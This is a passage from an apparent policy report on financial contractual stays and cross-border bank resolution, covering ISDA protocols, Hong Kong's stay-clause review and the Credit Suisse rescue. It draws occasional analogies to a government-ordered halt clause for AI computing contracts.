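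Section 2 covers ordinary American bankruptcy. There was no statutory stay on cross-defaults for the parties to accept, so the protocol creates one by contract. The stay generally lasts for one business day or 48 hours from the start of the proceedings, whichever is longer. If a holding company files on a Friday evening, the stay lasts through Monday; if it files on a Tuesday evening, the stay lasts until Thursday evening.

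The stay can become permanent if the counterparty is properly protected. If the bankrupt company had guaranteed the swaps, the guarantee must move to a new bridge company or another third party, or claims under it must get priority in the bankruptcy. The subsidiary must also keep paying. Section 2 does not stop a counterparty from terminating if the company it trades with itself goes bankrupt, fails to pay or fails to deliver collateral.

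### One swap from Friday to Tuesday

Suppose a London fund has an English-law swap with Tarn Bank and holds no collateral. On Friday the swap is worth $10 million to the fund, but dealers are nervous and would charge $12 million to replace it. Country A's resolution regime qualifies under the protocol, and its authority imposes a stay until the end of Monday. The Bank of England has not yet decided whether to recognise the stay.

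| Time | Without the protocol | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Friday evening | A's stay does not bind the fund in an English court | The fund has agreed to the stay by contract |
| Sunday | The fund sends a notice and the swap ends | A notice based on the resolution has no effect |
| Monday | The fund claims $12 million, and Tarn no longer has the swap as a hedge | Tarn makes a $400,000 payment that falls due, and the swap continues |
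| Tuesday | Tarn has to pay or dispute the claim, and buy a new hedge | If A has bailed Tarn in or moved the swap to a solvent buyer, the fund can no longer terminate because of the resolution |

If A's authority leaves the swap in the failed part of Tarn, the fund can terminate on Tuesday even under the protocol. By then it will have lost one working day, during which the price of a replacement swap may have risen or fallen.

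One fund would not bring Tarn down, but if 500 funds terminated identical swaps on Sunday, Tarn would owe them $6 billion, $1 billion more than the swaps were worth on Friday. That loss would equal a sixth of the equity the bail-in had just created. Another 500 counterparties might owe Tarn $10 million each, and they would have good reason to keep their swaps open and stop paying, as Lehman's counterparties did.

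### Why the banks signed and the funds waited

Eighteen of the world's largest derivatives dealers, including Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Credit Suisse, signed the protocol in November 2014, and its stay provisions took effect between them on 1 January 2015. ISDA said that stays would now cover more than 90% of these banks' outstanding derivatives by notional value. This figure is a poor guide to how many clients could still terminate their contracts when a bank entered resolution, because a few very large trades can outweigh thousands of clients' contracts.

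ISDA called the banks' adherence voluntary, but the Federal Reserve and the US deposit insurer, the FDIC, had told the most important banks to show in their resolution plans that they were amending their contracts. Each bank gave up rights against the other 17 and, in return, would benefit from the same restraint if it failed.

An investment fund gets no such exchange, because it is not a bank that anyone plans to resolve. By signing, it would give up a right to terminate its contracts early and gain only a slightly better chance of an orderly resolution, which it would get anyway if enough others signed. If it signed and others did not, it would have to wait while they terminated and took their cash. A manager with a duty to the fund's investors would find that hard to justify. ISDA acknowledged in its guide that regulators did not expect such firms to sign before rules required it.

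In November 2015, ISDA replaced the protocol with the Universal Resolution Stay Protocol. ISDA reported that 21 banking groups had signed at launch. The new version also covered securities lending and repos, in which a firm borrows cash by selling securities and agreeing to buy them back. ICMA and two other trade bodies wrote the annex for these contracts. The terms on stays hardly changed, and the investment funds still had not signed.

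### Forbidding the bank to trade

Britain's banking regulator can forbid a British bank to trade with a Texas pension fund until the fund accepts a British stay, though it cannot order the fund to accept one. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Contractual stays in financial contracts governed by third-country law* (2015) applied this method to contracts under non-European law. It barred a British bank from entering into a new contract, or materially amending an old one, unless the counterparty had agreed in an enforceable way to the limits on termination that would apply under British law.

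The rule took effect on 1 June 2016 for contracts with banks and investment firms, and on 1 January 2017 for everyone else. It also covered the bank's foreign financial subsidiaries if a British firm guaranteed or otherwise supported their contracts. JD Supra's *UK Banking Regulator Finalizes Rules* warned American firms that the rule would affect them indirectly if they traded with British banks.

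The regulator also wanted the rule to keep banks from helping their clients escape the British stay by writing contracts under New York law.

The regulator's final rule exempted contracts with clearing houses and payment systems outside Europe, because banks had no power to negotiate their fixed terms, which also caused trouble under Article 55. The regulator refused to exempt small counterparties because it feared that firms would exploit a threshold and thought it unfair to treat small clients differently depending on which law governed their contracts. The rule did not apply to existing contracts unless the parties materially changed them, but the Bank of England could order an individual bank to fix old contracts that would impede a resolution.

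In May 2016, ISDA launched another protocol, the Resolution Stay Jurisdictional Modular Protocol, for clients who had to comply with rules like this (ISDA, 2016). It has a separate module for each country with a finished rule, so a client can sign the British module without signing the Japanese one. ISDA (2016) explains that the modules follow each country's rule closely so that clients don't have to give up more than the rule requires. The British module also let a client choose which banks it applied to (ISDA, 2016). That module went further than the British rule by amending old contracts as well as new ones.

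### The American rules and the 2018 protocol

The United States followed in 2017. The Federal Reserve Board's *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important U.S. Banking Organizations* (2017) covers swaps, repos, securities loans and similar contracts, which American law calls qualified financial contracts. It applies to American G-SIBs and the American operations of foreign ones. The FDIC adopted a matching rule on 27 September, as ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Finalizes Limits on Qualified Financial Contracts* (2017) reports. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency adopted one for national banks in November, *Mandatory Contractual Stay Requirements for Qualified Financial Contracts* (2017).

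The rules address both gaps. A bank's contracts must limit default rights to the same extent as the two American resolution statutes, so that a foreign court can find the stay in the contract. The contracts also must not let a client terminate because one of the bank's affiliates has entered resolution or bankruptcy, with certain exceptions that protect creditors. The first requirement does not apply if American law expressly governs the contract and the client is based in the United States, because an American court would apply the statutes anyway.

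The American rules reach a long way. They cover the foreign subsidiaries of American G-SIBs, so a London fund that trades only with the London subsidiary of a New York bank has to accept the terms. The deadline depended on the client:

- 1 January 2019 for contracts between two companies that are both subject to the rules;
- 1 July 2019 for contracts with most other financial firms;
- 1 January 2020 for contracts with everyone else, including banks with assets of $10 billion or less.

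A client could refuse to sign, but every company in its group would then have to stop trading with the bank and with all the bank's affiliates that were subject to the rules.

ISDA (2018) published a protocol for these rules that July. The regulators had set its main terms in advance by promising to treat any contract amended by a protocol with those terms as compliant. According to ISDA's guide, the regulators also gave clients a reason to prefer the protocol to separate amendments with each bank.

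| | Signing the US protocol | Amending contracts separately |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | Every covered bank that has signed | The client can choose among banking groups |
| Which resolution regimes | The American ones and those of France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland and Britain | The American ones are enough |
| Protection if the bank's affiliate fails | Stronger | Weaker |

Clients who sign get better protection, but they cannot exclude a bank they distrust, and they must accept five foreign resolution regimes as well as the American ones. This was probably a worthwhile trade-off for the regulators, because each signature covered many banks at once and made the contracts more uniform.

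A government that required cloud companies to use a halt clause could copy this incentive by offering better terms, such as a guaranteed return of data, to customers who signed a standard text. But the banking rules were hard to escape because a large investor can hardly avoid all the G-SIBs, and several governments were writing similar rules at about the same time. An AI developer that expects trouble with one government may be able to rent from a provider in a country without such a rule.

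### How many have signed

The US protocol had 33,013 parties on 17 November 2026, by ISDA's count. The universal protocol of 2015, which has much the same terms, had 400 parties in ISDA's list of November 2024.

The comparison is only suggestive evidence that compulsion made clients sign, because ISDA never expected most of them to sign the 2015 version. The order of events is better evidence, since clients had been free to accept a stay since November 2014, and both ISDA and the regulators assumed they would wait for rules.

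Far fewer parties have joined the modular protocol. ISDA listed 2,133 for Japan in July 2026 and 161 for Singapore in August 2025. Its most recent counts for France and Italy are older, at 169 in May 2024 and 56 in May 2023. Clients can also accept a stay in a separate agreement with their bank, so a short list does not prove that many contracts lack a stay.

The lists are also a poor measure of coverage because an investment manager that signs for 300 funds may appear only under its own name, while a corporate group may appear dozens of times. A regulator that wants to know what share of contracts contains a stay clause has to ask the banks, as Hong Kong's regulator has done.

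### Objections and concessions

The Prudential Regulation Authority received 13 responses to its draft rule. Respondents supported its aims, but some preferred statutes in the long run, as investment funds had also told the FSB. One asked the regulator to drop the contractual approach. The regulator supported statutes too but would not wait for them.

Respondents also complained that British banks' subsidiaries abroad, for example in Asia, would have to demand a clause that their local competitors did not need. The regulator responded by exempting subsidiaries whose contracts no British firm guaranteed or supported, and postponing the start dates so that other countries could catch up. It accepted that one contract might need clauses for several countries' stays but did not expect them to conflict. One respondent wanted an exception for physical commodities, in case a failing bank did not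 deliver the goods. The regulator thought this unnecessary because the British stay on termination rights protects the bank only while it keeps performing its obligations.

A deeper objection to section 2 is that it takes away some of the cross-default rights that American bankruptcy law lets counterparties use, without any change in the statute. In its guide, ISDA denies that this extends the reach of bankruptcy law, because a counterparty can still terminate if the company it trades with goes bankrupt. That answers only part of the objection, since section 2 still restricts cross-default rights, which Lehman's counterparties used. The better defence is that the restriction comes with conditions, above all that the subsidiary keeps paying and that the guarantee remains good.

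Those who signed in 2014 could also opt out in some circumstances. If a country later changed its resolution regime in a way that made creditors' termination rights harder to enforce, a party could opt out of future resolutions under that regime. A party could also opt out if a bank's home country had not restricted other counterparties' rights by a set date (1 January 2018 for the six main countries), so that the first signatories would not be the only ones who had to wait to terminate their contracts. The 2018 protocol removed or narrowed some of these opt-outs, which were less necessary because the rules by then bound nearly everyone who traded with the largest banks.

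Customers would probably demand more before accepting an AI halt clause. A fund that signs a stay knows that within about two days it will either have a solvent counterparty or regain its right to terminate. A halt order has no natural end, and a customer that depends on the system could lose its business while it waits. A limit on how long a halt could last without a fresh decision would make the clause much easier to accept.

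### No known use

No authority appears to have invoked a stay under any of the four protocols. ISDA publishes British and American legal opinions on the modular protocol, but no court seems to have ruled on whether a counterparty that signed may still terminate.

English and New York judges would probably uphold the clause, as they would a bail-in clause. A counterparty that wanted to terminate would do better to argue that the bank had failed to perform than to challenge the clause. Tarn may have to make thousands of payments and collateral transfers on the Monday after its resolution, with its staff exhausted and other banks wary of dealing with it. Missing the $400,000 payment to the London fund could be enough to let the fund terminate.

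## Hong Kong's review of its stay clauses

In April 2025 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the city's banks and would resolve them if they failed, published a review of the stay clauses in large banks' contracts. HKMA asked the banks what share of their contracts by value contained the clause, whereas ISDA's lists count signatures. By the end of 2024 nearly all the contracts that needed the clause had it. But more than a quarter of the banks' contracts were with clearing houses and exchanges, which don't have to accept the clause.

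### Which contracts need the clause

Hong Kong's resolution law has let HKMA suspend early termination rights since July 2017. According to HKMA's *ST-1 Resolution Planning* (2021), a guide for banks, this stay starts when HKMA publishes its resolution order and must end by the close of the next business day. A stay that starts on Friday evening can therefore last until the end of Monday.

*Financial Institutions (Resolution) Ordinance (Cap. 628)* (2021), a government briefing paper for legislators, says that a foreign court might not give effect to the stay, or might do so too late. The HKMA responded with the *Financial Institutions (Resolution) (Contractual Recognition of Suspension of Termination Rights—Banking Sector) Rules* (2021), which took effect on 27 August 2021. The rules apply to banks incorporated in Hong Kong and their local holding companies. They also apply to other companies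 in the group, but only for contracts that the bank or holding company guarantees or otherwise supports.

A contract needs the clause if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is a contract for securities, commodities, derivatives or currency, other than interbank borrowing for three months or less.
- Foreign law governs it.
- It gives the counterparty a termination right.
- The counterparty is not a government, a central bank or a piece of market infrastructure such as a clearing house.

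The HKMA first proposed to include central banks. It dropped that proposal after five respondents to its consultation pointed out that a bank would find it hard to get a central bank to renegotiate, according to the HKMA's conclusions, *適用於認可機構的暫停金融合約終止權的規則* (2020).

Banks had until August 2023 to add the clause to contracts with G-SIBs and with other banks licensed in Hong Kong, and until February 2024 to add it to contracts with everyone else. A contract signed before the rules began can stay as it is until the parties renew it or materially amend it. Changing the governing law or the size of the trades it covers counts as a material amendment. Changing an address does not, and neither does amending the contract only to comply with another country's stay rules, though the HKMA encourages banks to add the Hong Kong clause at the same time.

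The bank must include the stay clause, and a counterparty commits no offence by refusing it. A bank that leaves the clause out of a contract must report the omission, and HKMA can demand a plan to fix it. Ignoring that demand without a reasonable excuse is a crime, with a modest fine for the bank and up to six months in prison for a responsible officer. The more serious threat is probably HKMA's power to order a bank to change its structure or operations if missing clauses would significantly obstruct its resolution.

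Under the rules, the HKMA keeps its power to suspend termination rights even if a contract lacks the clause. The stay should therefore bind the counterparty in Hong Kong's courts, and the clause is needed for disputes elsewhere.

### How much the clause covers

The review covers Hong Kong's systemically important banks and other large banks with active resolution plans. On 31 December 2024, these banks had financial contracts with a notional value of about HKD 94 trillion (US$12 trillion). The rules covered 65% of that amount. The HKMA also breaks down the remaining 35%, so readers can work out how far a Hong Kong stay would reach.

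| Type of contract | Share of the total | HKD trillion | What a stay relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the rules | 65% | 61.1 | The clause |
| With clearing houses, exchanges and similar bodies | 27.4% | 25.8 | Nothing, since the law exempts them |
| Under Hong Kong law | 6.7% | 6.3 | The statute |
| With governments and central banks | 0.6% | 0.5 | No clause required |
| No termination right | 0.4% | 0.3 | No stay needed |

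The 27.4% comes from multiplying three of HKMA's figures. Of all the contracts, 35% were out of scope, 80% of those were with exempt counterparties, and 98% of the contracts with exempt counterparties were with market infrastructure (0.35 × 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.274).

The table also shows why Hong Kong needed the clause. Excluding exempt counterparties, only about 9% of the contracts that a counterparty could terminate were under Hong Kong law. Without the clause, a stay on the other 91% would have depended on foreign courts. Several respondents had correctly warned in 2020 that the rules would catch more contracts than similar rules in other major financial centres, because many markets do not use Hong Kong law.

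English law governed 94% of the covered contracts by value, American law 3%, and Japanese and Australian law about 1% each. The ISDA Master Agreement accounted for 96%, which made drafting easier because one clause could fit almost every contract. But a single English ruling against that clause would put about HKD 57 trillion of contracts in doubt. The HKMA could still ask the Bank of England to recognise the stay under the Banking Act, although the stay might well expire before the Bank answered.

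By the end of 2024 the banks had amended contracts worth more than HKD 60 trillion, with over 5,700 counterparties. Allowing for rounding, that is at least 97% of the covered total. Some of the rest may be old contracts that do not yet need the clause.

This is an impressive result, but it is measured by notional value, which could overstate the share of counterparties that had signed. G-SIBs accounted for 61% of the covered contracts, other banks for 23%, other financial firms for 13% and companies outside finance for only 3%. The banks could therefore have failed to sign up all of their clients outside finance and still reported 97%. The review does not give the number of counterparties that had yet to sign. Clients outside finance would be unlikely to bring down a bank by terminating their swaps, but a regulator that wanted to know how many customers had accepted an AI halt clause would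 need to count customers as well as money or computing capacity.

### Why clearing houses are exempt

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and must pay the side that is owed money even if the other side fails. It protects itself by collecting collateral and, if a member defaults, by closing out that member's trades quickly. If it had to wait two days while prices moved, the losses could spread to its other members. The resolution ordinance therefore exempts market infrastructure from the stay, wherever it is based, and the HKMA's rules follow the ordinance. Governments and central banks are exempt only from the requirement to include a stay clause in contracts.

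One respondent asked whether the rules could work if ordinary counterparties had to wait while a clearing house could terminate at once. The HKMA replied that a failing bank must keep its access to payment and clearing systems to continue serving customers, and that it was trying to agree with their operators in advance on what would happen in a resolution. It had already secured changes to the rules of Hong Kong's interbank payment system and its debt securities clearing system.

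HKMA has much less influence over foreign clearing houses. Under its *FMI-1 Resolution Planning* (2024), it expects banks to prepare to keep their access to essential services. This includes finding out what each operator would require of them in a resolution and planning how to meet those requirements. HKMA also encourages banks to negotiate "resolution-proof" terms with the operators. Banks have little bargaining power, as European banks found when they tried to get clearing systems to accept bail-in clauses.

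Preparation has since become more closely tied to a bank's licence. Conventus Law reports that HKMA's licensing guideline, updated in February 2026, refers to the expectations on access. A clearing house also has little reason to expel a member that keeps delivering collateral on time, since a forced close-out is risky for it too. But HKMA has to rely on clearing houses' self-interest and whatever terms the banks have negotiated for 27% of the contracts by value.

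If a Hong Kong bank clears its trades through another bank that belongs to the clearing house, its contract with that other bank still needs the clause despite the exemption. HKMA refused a request to exempt such arrangements and also refused to exempt contracts between companies in the same group.

### Who signed the protocol and who was slow

ISDA (2021) published a Hong Kong module for its modular protocol in September 2021, a month after the rules took effect. The protocol accounted for 46% of the covered contracts by value, and separate amendments with individual banks accounted for the other 54%.

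According to the HKMA, banks and other financial firms tended to choose the protocol because they had signed similar ones for other countries, while other clients usually preferred a separate amendment. ISDA's $500 fee may have deterred some small clients from using the protocol.

The explanation cannot be complete. Banks accounted for 84% of the covered contracts, so even if all other clients had chosen separate amendments, they would account for only 16 of the 54 percentage points. The other 38 must be contracts with banks, so at least 45% of the contracts with banks, by value, were amended separately. Contracts within banking groups may be part of the reason. A Hong Kong subsidiary hardly needs a protocol to amend its swaps with its own parent, and the two may trade in very large amounts. HKMA's figures do not separate these contracts, so this is a guess.

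Corporate and institutional clients, small and medium-sized businesses, and financial firms in places with no stay rules of their own were the slowest to agree. HKMA attributes the delay mainly to unfamiliarity. A manufacturer that buys currency forwards to protect its export earnings has probably never thought about bank resolution, and its lawyers will want to know why it should give up a right. Some banks spoke directly to their clients' managers, and some produced podcasts or lists of questions and answers. HSBC's lawyers and project staff explain the rules in its podcast *So what about the HKMA Contractual Stays?*

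During the 2020 consultation, three respondents asked for a third, later deadline for clients such as smaller companies. The HKMA declined to add a general one but gave itself the power to extend the deadline for particular contracts. Like the British regulator, it rejected an exemption for small clients or small trades.

### Dormant contracts and poor records

The exception for old contracts caused a practical problem. Suppose a company signed a master agreement with a Hong Kong bank in 2018, hedged one shipment and then stopped trading. The agreement has no stay clause and doesn't need one. In 2024 the company calls the bank to buy another currency forward. The new trade can bring the old agreement within the rules, but the dealer sees an existing client with its paperwork in order and may complete the trade in minutes.

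Some banks failed to spot these revived contracts in time. Others avoided the problem by amending all their old contracts, whether the rules required it or not. Banks also introduced checks before or after each trade. Checking beforehand is better, because a later check finds a contract that already breaks the rules, and the client has less reason to sign an amendment once the trade is done.

A halt clause for computing could have the same problem with old cloud accounts. If the duty applied only to new contracts, a developer could use an account it had opened years earlier for a large training run. The rule would need to apply when a customer asks for a large amount of new capacity, and the provider would have to check for the clause before supplying it.

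The HKMA also tested whether the banks could produce accurate summaries of their contracts, and found weaknesses. One bank had adopted its parent group's system without adapting it to Hong Kong's rules or to local products. Its staff had to fill the gaps by hand, and some of the data was wrong. Several other banks had trouble collecting complete and accurate information on time, partly because different departments traded financial contracts for different purposes.

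These failures would be serious over a resolution weekend, when HKMA needs to know which counterparties can still terminate, how much the bank would then owe them, and whom to call first. A bank may have a signed clause in every contract and still be unable to answer those questions in time. HKMA reports that the banks have dealt with the weaknesses it found, but its coverage figures come from the same banks' reports.

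### When the stay ends

Hong Kong's resolution ordinance lets HKMA require a clause only for the temporary stay, which leaves a gap that the coverage figures do not show. According to HKMA's *Stays on Termination Rights*, the ordinance also provides that a resolution alone should not trigger certain default provisions as long as the bank keeps performing its obligations. Unlike the stay, that protection has no two-day limit. If HKMA bailed in a bank over a weekend, a counterparty with an English-law swap would have agreed to wait only until the end of Monday. On Tuesday it could argue that the longer-lasting protection exists only in Hong Kong law and does not bind it.

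HKMA raised this in its 2020 consultation, and every respondent who took a position supported extending the clause. The extension would need a change to the ordinance, which HKMA said it would consider. According to Conventus Law, the amendment to the ordinance that HKMA took forward in February 2026 instead concerns a public-interest condition for starting a resolution.

Even during the stay, a compliant contract may not be enough. The HKMA can ask for a legal opinion that the clause is enforceable, but it does not routinely do so or check that the bank has done its own research. The review counts contracts that the banks say they have amended, and it contains no evidence on how counterparties would behave in a crisis.

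HKMA warns that a nervous counterparty may also protect itself by calling for collateral, demanding extra margin or pressing for faster settlement. If the bank cannot meet a demand that the contract allows, the counterparty may be able to terminate despite the stay. HKMA therefore wants banks to forecast their cash needs hour by hour and to prepare messages for their main counterparties in advance. Some banks have written manuals for a resolution weekend and rehearsed them. A rehearsal can show whether staff can find the contracts and send the messages, but it is a much weaker test of whether the bank would have enough cash on Monday.

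## Credit Suisse in 2023 and the limits of prepared cross-border bail-in

In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had a plan ready to bail in Credit Suisse, a G-SIB, and had gone through it with the foreign authorities whose help they would need. No authorities had come so close to resolving a G-SIB before. Instead of using the plan, the government arranged a merger with UBS, the country's other giant bank, over the weekend of 18 and 19 March and passed emergency law to make it possible.

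### From the run to the weekend

The first run on Credit Suisse came in October 2022, after a ratings downgrade and rumours on social media. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (October 2023) reports that clients and other institutions withdrew as much as CHF 12–15 billion a day. The bank had entered the autumn with CHF 230 billion of cash and assets it could easily sell, enough for two to three weeks at that pace, and it survived the run without central bank help.

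The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 started a second run on Credit Suisse, which had just delayed its annual report. A large shareholder had also ruled out buying more shares. On Wednesday 15 March the bank asked the Swiss National Bank for liquidity, which eventually came to CHF 50 billion. That evening the central bank and FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator and resolution authority, announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday FINMA considered it no longer viable. It still had more capital than the rules required, but it was running out of cash to meet withdrawals.

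FINMA had been preparing since the previous summer. It had valued the bank in November and March and cut the time it needed to launch a resolution from 7–10 days to 5. On Saturday morning the foreign authorities received near-final drafts of the documents.

The plan and the merger treated investors very differently. Additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, in the second row, count towards a bank's capital, and under their terms, investors lose their money if the bank gets into serious trouble.

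| | Prepared resolution | Merger |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion |
| AT1 bondholders | Lose everything | Lose everything, about CHF 16 billion at face value |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | Receive new shares instead of their bonds | Keep their bonds |
| Central bank liquidity | CHF 100 billion, guaranteed by the state | Up to CHF 200 billion, half of it guaranteed by the state |
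| Losses on assets | Fall on shareholders and bondholders | UBS bears the first CHF 5 billion of losses on certain assets, the state the next CHF 9 billion |

With a bail-in, Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with equity of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count for more), compared with an international minimum of 4.5%. The merger instead left the state at risk of loss until August 2023, when UBS gave up the guarantee. Credit Suisse had repaid the state-backed loans by the end of May.

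The plan was "ready" except for a major legal gap. Switzerland had only a draft of the permanent law that would allow state-guaranteed liquidity for a bank in resolution. The government enacted the scheme by emergency decree that weekend, and would have had to do the same if it had chosen the bail-in.

### Why the government preferred a merger

The Swiss authorities considered a merger, a resolution and nationalisation, and rejected nationalisation early. They thought a takeover by UBS would immediately give clients and markets certainty. Converting more than CHF 50 billion of debt into shares, days after several American banks had failed, might have spread the panic. BusinessLIVE (2023) reports that the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, was unwilling to let Switzerland be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank. FINMA regarded resolution as a last resort, but told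 the FSB that it would have gone ahead with it if the merger talks had failed.

It is hard to know whether a bail-in would have spread the panic. The FSB's reviewers spoke to 13 large global investors in July 2023, and the prevailing view was that markets had expected a resolution and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to the bank. A Swiss expert group heard much the same from most of the people it interviewed, but concluded that nobody could predict the effect reliably. These interviews took place after the danger had passed, when it was easy to be calm about the losses a bail-in would have imposed on bondholders.

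The stronger argument for the merger is that a bail-in creates capital, while Credit Suisse's immediate problem was that clients no longer trusted it. Even a bank with a 44% equity ratio fails if its clients keep leaving. Clients could rely on UBS's reputation from Monday morning, whereas a recapitalised Credit Suisse would have had to persuade them that its new managers had a credible plan. FINMA meant to convert all the bonds, not just some, so that the extra capital could pay for a long restructuring, but this would have helped only if clients stayed long enough.

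The FSB concluded that the episode had shown its framework was sound, because the Swiss had an alternative they could have carried out. That is a generous reading from a body that wrote the standard and prepared the review in consultation with the authorities involved. The more useful evidence is that the host authorities confirmed they were ready to support a resolution and were confident it could go ahead. A lack of foreign cooperation therefore doesn't seem to have been the deciding factor, although the risks people later suggested as reasons for avoiding a bail-in included its mechanics.

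A government with the power to halt AI projects abroad might also hesitate to be the first to use it. But it could practise by ordering a foreign provider to suspend a test account for an hour. Bank authorities can't test a bail-in this way, because they can't bail in a small part of a working bank.

### Bonds under English law

Some of the bonds FINMA planned to convert were governed by English law, so the Gibbs rule applied to them as it would to Tarn's swaps. FINMA dealt with this by involving host authorities while it was still drafting the resolution order. The authorities worked from English translations of unfinished German documents, and some began preparing to recognise the order.

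In the PrivatBank case, by contrast, the request for recognition came only after the bail-in. For Credit Suisse, having the order on Saturday morning made a Bank of England decision by Monday at least conceivable, but the Bank never had to make one. No bondholder got the chance to challenge such a decision, and no swap counterparty had to choose between honouring a Swiss stay and sending a termination notice. FINMA expected some legal and operational problems to remain after the weekend, however much it prepared.

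### American investors and the Securities Act

Recognition would not have solved a separate problem with US securities law. American investors held a significant portion of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds. Under the Securities Act of 1933, anyone who offers or sells securities must register the offer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. SEC staff consider swapping a bond for new shares a sale, even when a foreign authority orders it. The Act applies to bonds held by American investors whatever the currency or governing law, so a bank cannot avoid it by choosing English or Swiss law.

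Registration was out of the question over a weekend. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that it typically takes several months of review and comment. The likeliest exemption was section 3(a)(9), which has three conditions:

- The company that owes the bonds must also issue the new shares.
- It must issue them only to its existing bondholders.
- Nobody may receive a commission for persuading holders to take part.

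The Swiss plan seems to fit the exemption. Credit Suisse would have issued its own shares to its own bondholders. A plan that gave them shares in a separate bridge bank would probably have failed the first condition. The bondholders also had no choice, so nobody needed to persuade them. Cleary Gottlieb thought the exemption should apply to most bail-ins.

But the SEC did not confirm exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse had to establish that one applied, relying on its American lawyers' opinion. The rules against fraud would have applied even to an exempt exchange, and the bank would have needed to give investors current financial information that reflected the bail-in. SEC staff thought this information would be difficult to compile over a weekend without preparation. FINMA had worked out an approach that it expected to comply with both countries' laws, while SEC staff told the FSB that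 there would have been legal challenges. Both could be right, because bondholders can sue over a lawful plan.

The merger also had to satisfy American securities law. UBS filed a prospectus with the SEC for the shares it was issuing to Credit Suisse's shareholders, and the deal did not close until 12 June. This delay was possible because the announcement and the liquidity support had already stopped the run, whereas a bail-in cannot wait three months for its new shares.

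The law firm Davis Polk points out that American banks have a separate exemption, unavailable to foreign banks, for new securities issued when their holding companies are restructured in bankruptcy.

The SEC's staff has since reduced the uncertainty with two no-action letters, in which it said it would not recommend enforcement against a described transaction. The first went to the Bank of England in April 2026. In a British bail-in, bondholders first receive interim certificates and later exchange them for shares. The staff accepted that this extra step did not rule out section 3(a)(9), but Davis Polk warns that the staff's position seems to depend on the certificates being non-transferable. Other countries with large banks use certificates that investors can trade.

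The second letter, dated 8 July 2026, was a reply to UBS. The law-firm blog freewritings.law (2026) reports that it covers a bail-in in which FINMA orders UBS to convert its bonds directly into new UBS shares, without issuing certificates in between. The plan for Credit Suisse had essentially the same structure.

Both letters still treat the exchange as a sale and leave the bank to rely on a lawyer's opinion that the exemption is available. They cover only what the SEC's staff would do, so they don't prevent a bondholder from suing. A formal rule would be firmer, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told the staff in April to prepare one for foreign bail-ins in general. The SEC's July agenda includes a project on resolution transactions, according to freewritings.law, but no proposal seems to have followed yet.

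It took three years to get this much assurance about an exemption that practitioners already thought applied. An AI halt clause could run into similar trouble with host-country laws unrelated to recognition. For instance, a cloud company that had agreed to cut off a customer might also have a legal duty to keep a hospital's systems running on the same servers.

### The write-down of the AT1 bonds

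FINMA did not carry out the bail-in it had prepared, but it separately ordered Credit Suisse to write off its AT1 bonds, and the bank wrote off all of them on 19 March. The market had valued the bonds at only about CHF 5 billion two days earlier, so investors already expected large losses. They were outraged that shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received CHF 3 billion. Under the prepared resolution, both the AT1 holders and the shareholders would have lost everything.

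A write-down under a bond's own terms doesn't need recognition abroad. Suppose a bank called Tarn has AT1 bonds under New York law, with terms that reduce the debt to zero if country A gives Tarn public support. A gives the support, and a holder sues in New York. The judge finds that the event has occurred and concludes, under New York law alone, that Tarn owes nothing. Tarn's ordinary bonds contain no such term, so a bail-in of those still needs recognition.

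The Swiss authorities presented the Credit Suisse write-down as contractual. According to the FSB, public financial support for the bank triggered the write-down under the bonds' terms. But FINMA (2025) acknowledges that it based the write-down order partly on the government's emergency ordinance.

About 3,000 investors appealed to the Federal Administrative Court. The Swiss banking-law site cdbf.ch (2025) puts the number of proceedings at 360. On 1 October 2025 the court revoked FINMA's order in a test case brought by three of the investors. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) gives the court's two main reasons. The court found that the event described in the contract had not occurred, because Credit Suisse was sufficiently capitalised and met its regulatory requirements in March 2023. It also found that the provision of the emergency ordinance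 on which FINMA relied was unconstitutional.

The first reason also matters outside Switzerland. If the contractual event did not occur, the write-down rests on a government order alone, and a holder of similar bonds under foreign law could ask a foreign court to ignore it. A clause that works without recognition when the trigger is undisputed may therefore need recognition when bondholders dispute it. The authorities' statement on the Wednesday that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements probably did not help their case.

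An AI halt clause should therefore take effect when a named authority issues an order, not when a system becomes "dangerous" or a developer "loses control". A court can quickly establish whether an order exists, but could spend years deciding whether a system was dangerous.

The court left open whether to reverse the write-down, so the ruling did not return any money to bondholders. Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025) puts the value of the written-down bonds at CHF 16.5 billion. FINMA announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the Federal Administrative Court suspended the remaining cases until the Supreme Court decides (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). It is also unclear who would pay if the write-down were cancelled. In *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt*, Clancy and Wilkes (2025) write that this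 could leave UBS with billions in liabilities, "or not".

Bondholders also sued Switzerland in New York. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and not as a private participant in the market, according to Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026). American courts generally cannot hear claims against a foreign state over its acts of government, though they can hear some claims over its commercial dealings. The ruling protects Switzerland from being sued but does not recognize the write-down, and a suit against a bank over what it owes would raise different questions.

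On 22 October 2026, 43 months after the write-down, Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) described the AT1 case as still pending before the Federal Supreme Court. The court has decided two related disputes in the state's favour. It dismissed a claim for damages against the state and upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026). It also overturned a lower court's ruling and allowed the finance ministry's cancellation of bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of management (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026).

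These rulings probably improve FINMA's chances of winning on the emergency ordinance. They are less relevant to whether the event specified in the bond contracts occurred, but FINMA may not need to win on that point if the courts uphold the ordinance.

### Who knew what before Monday

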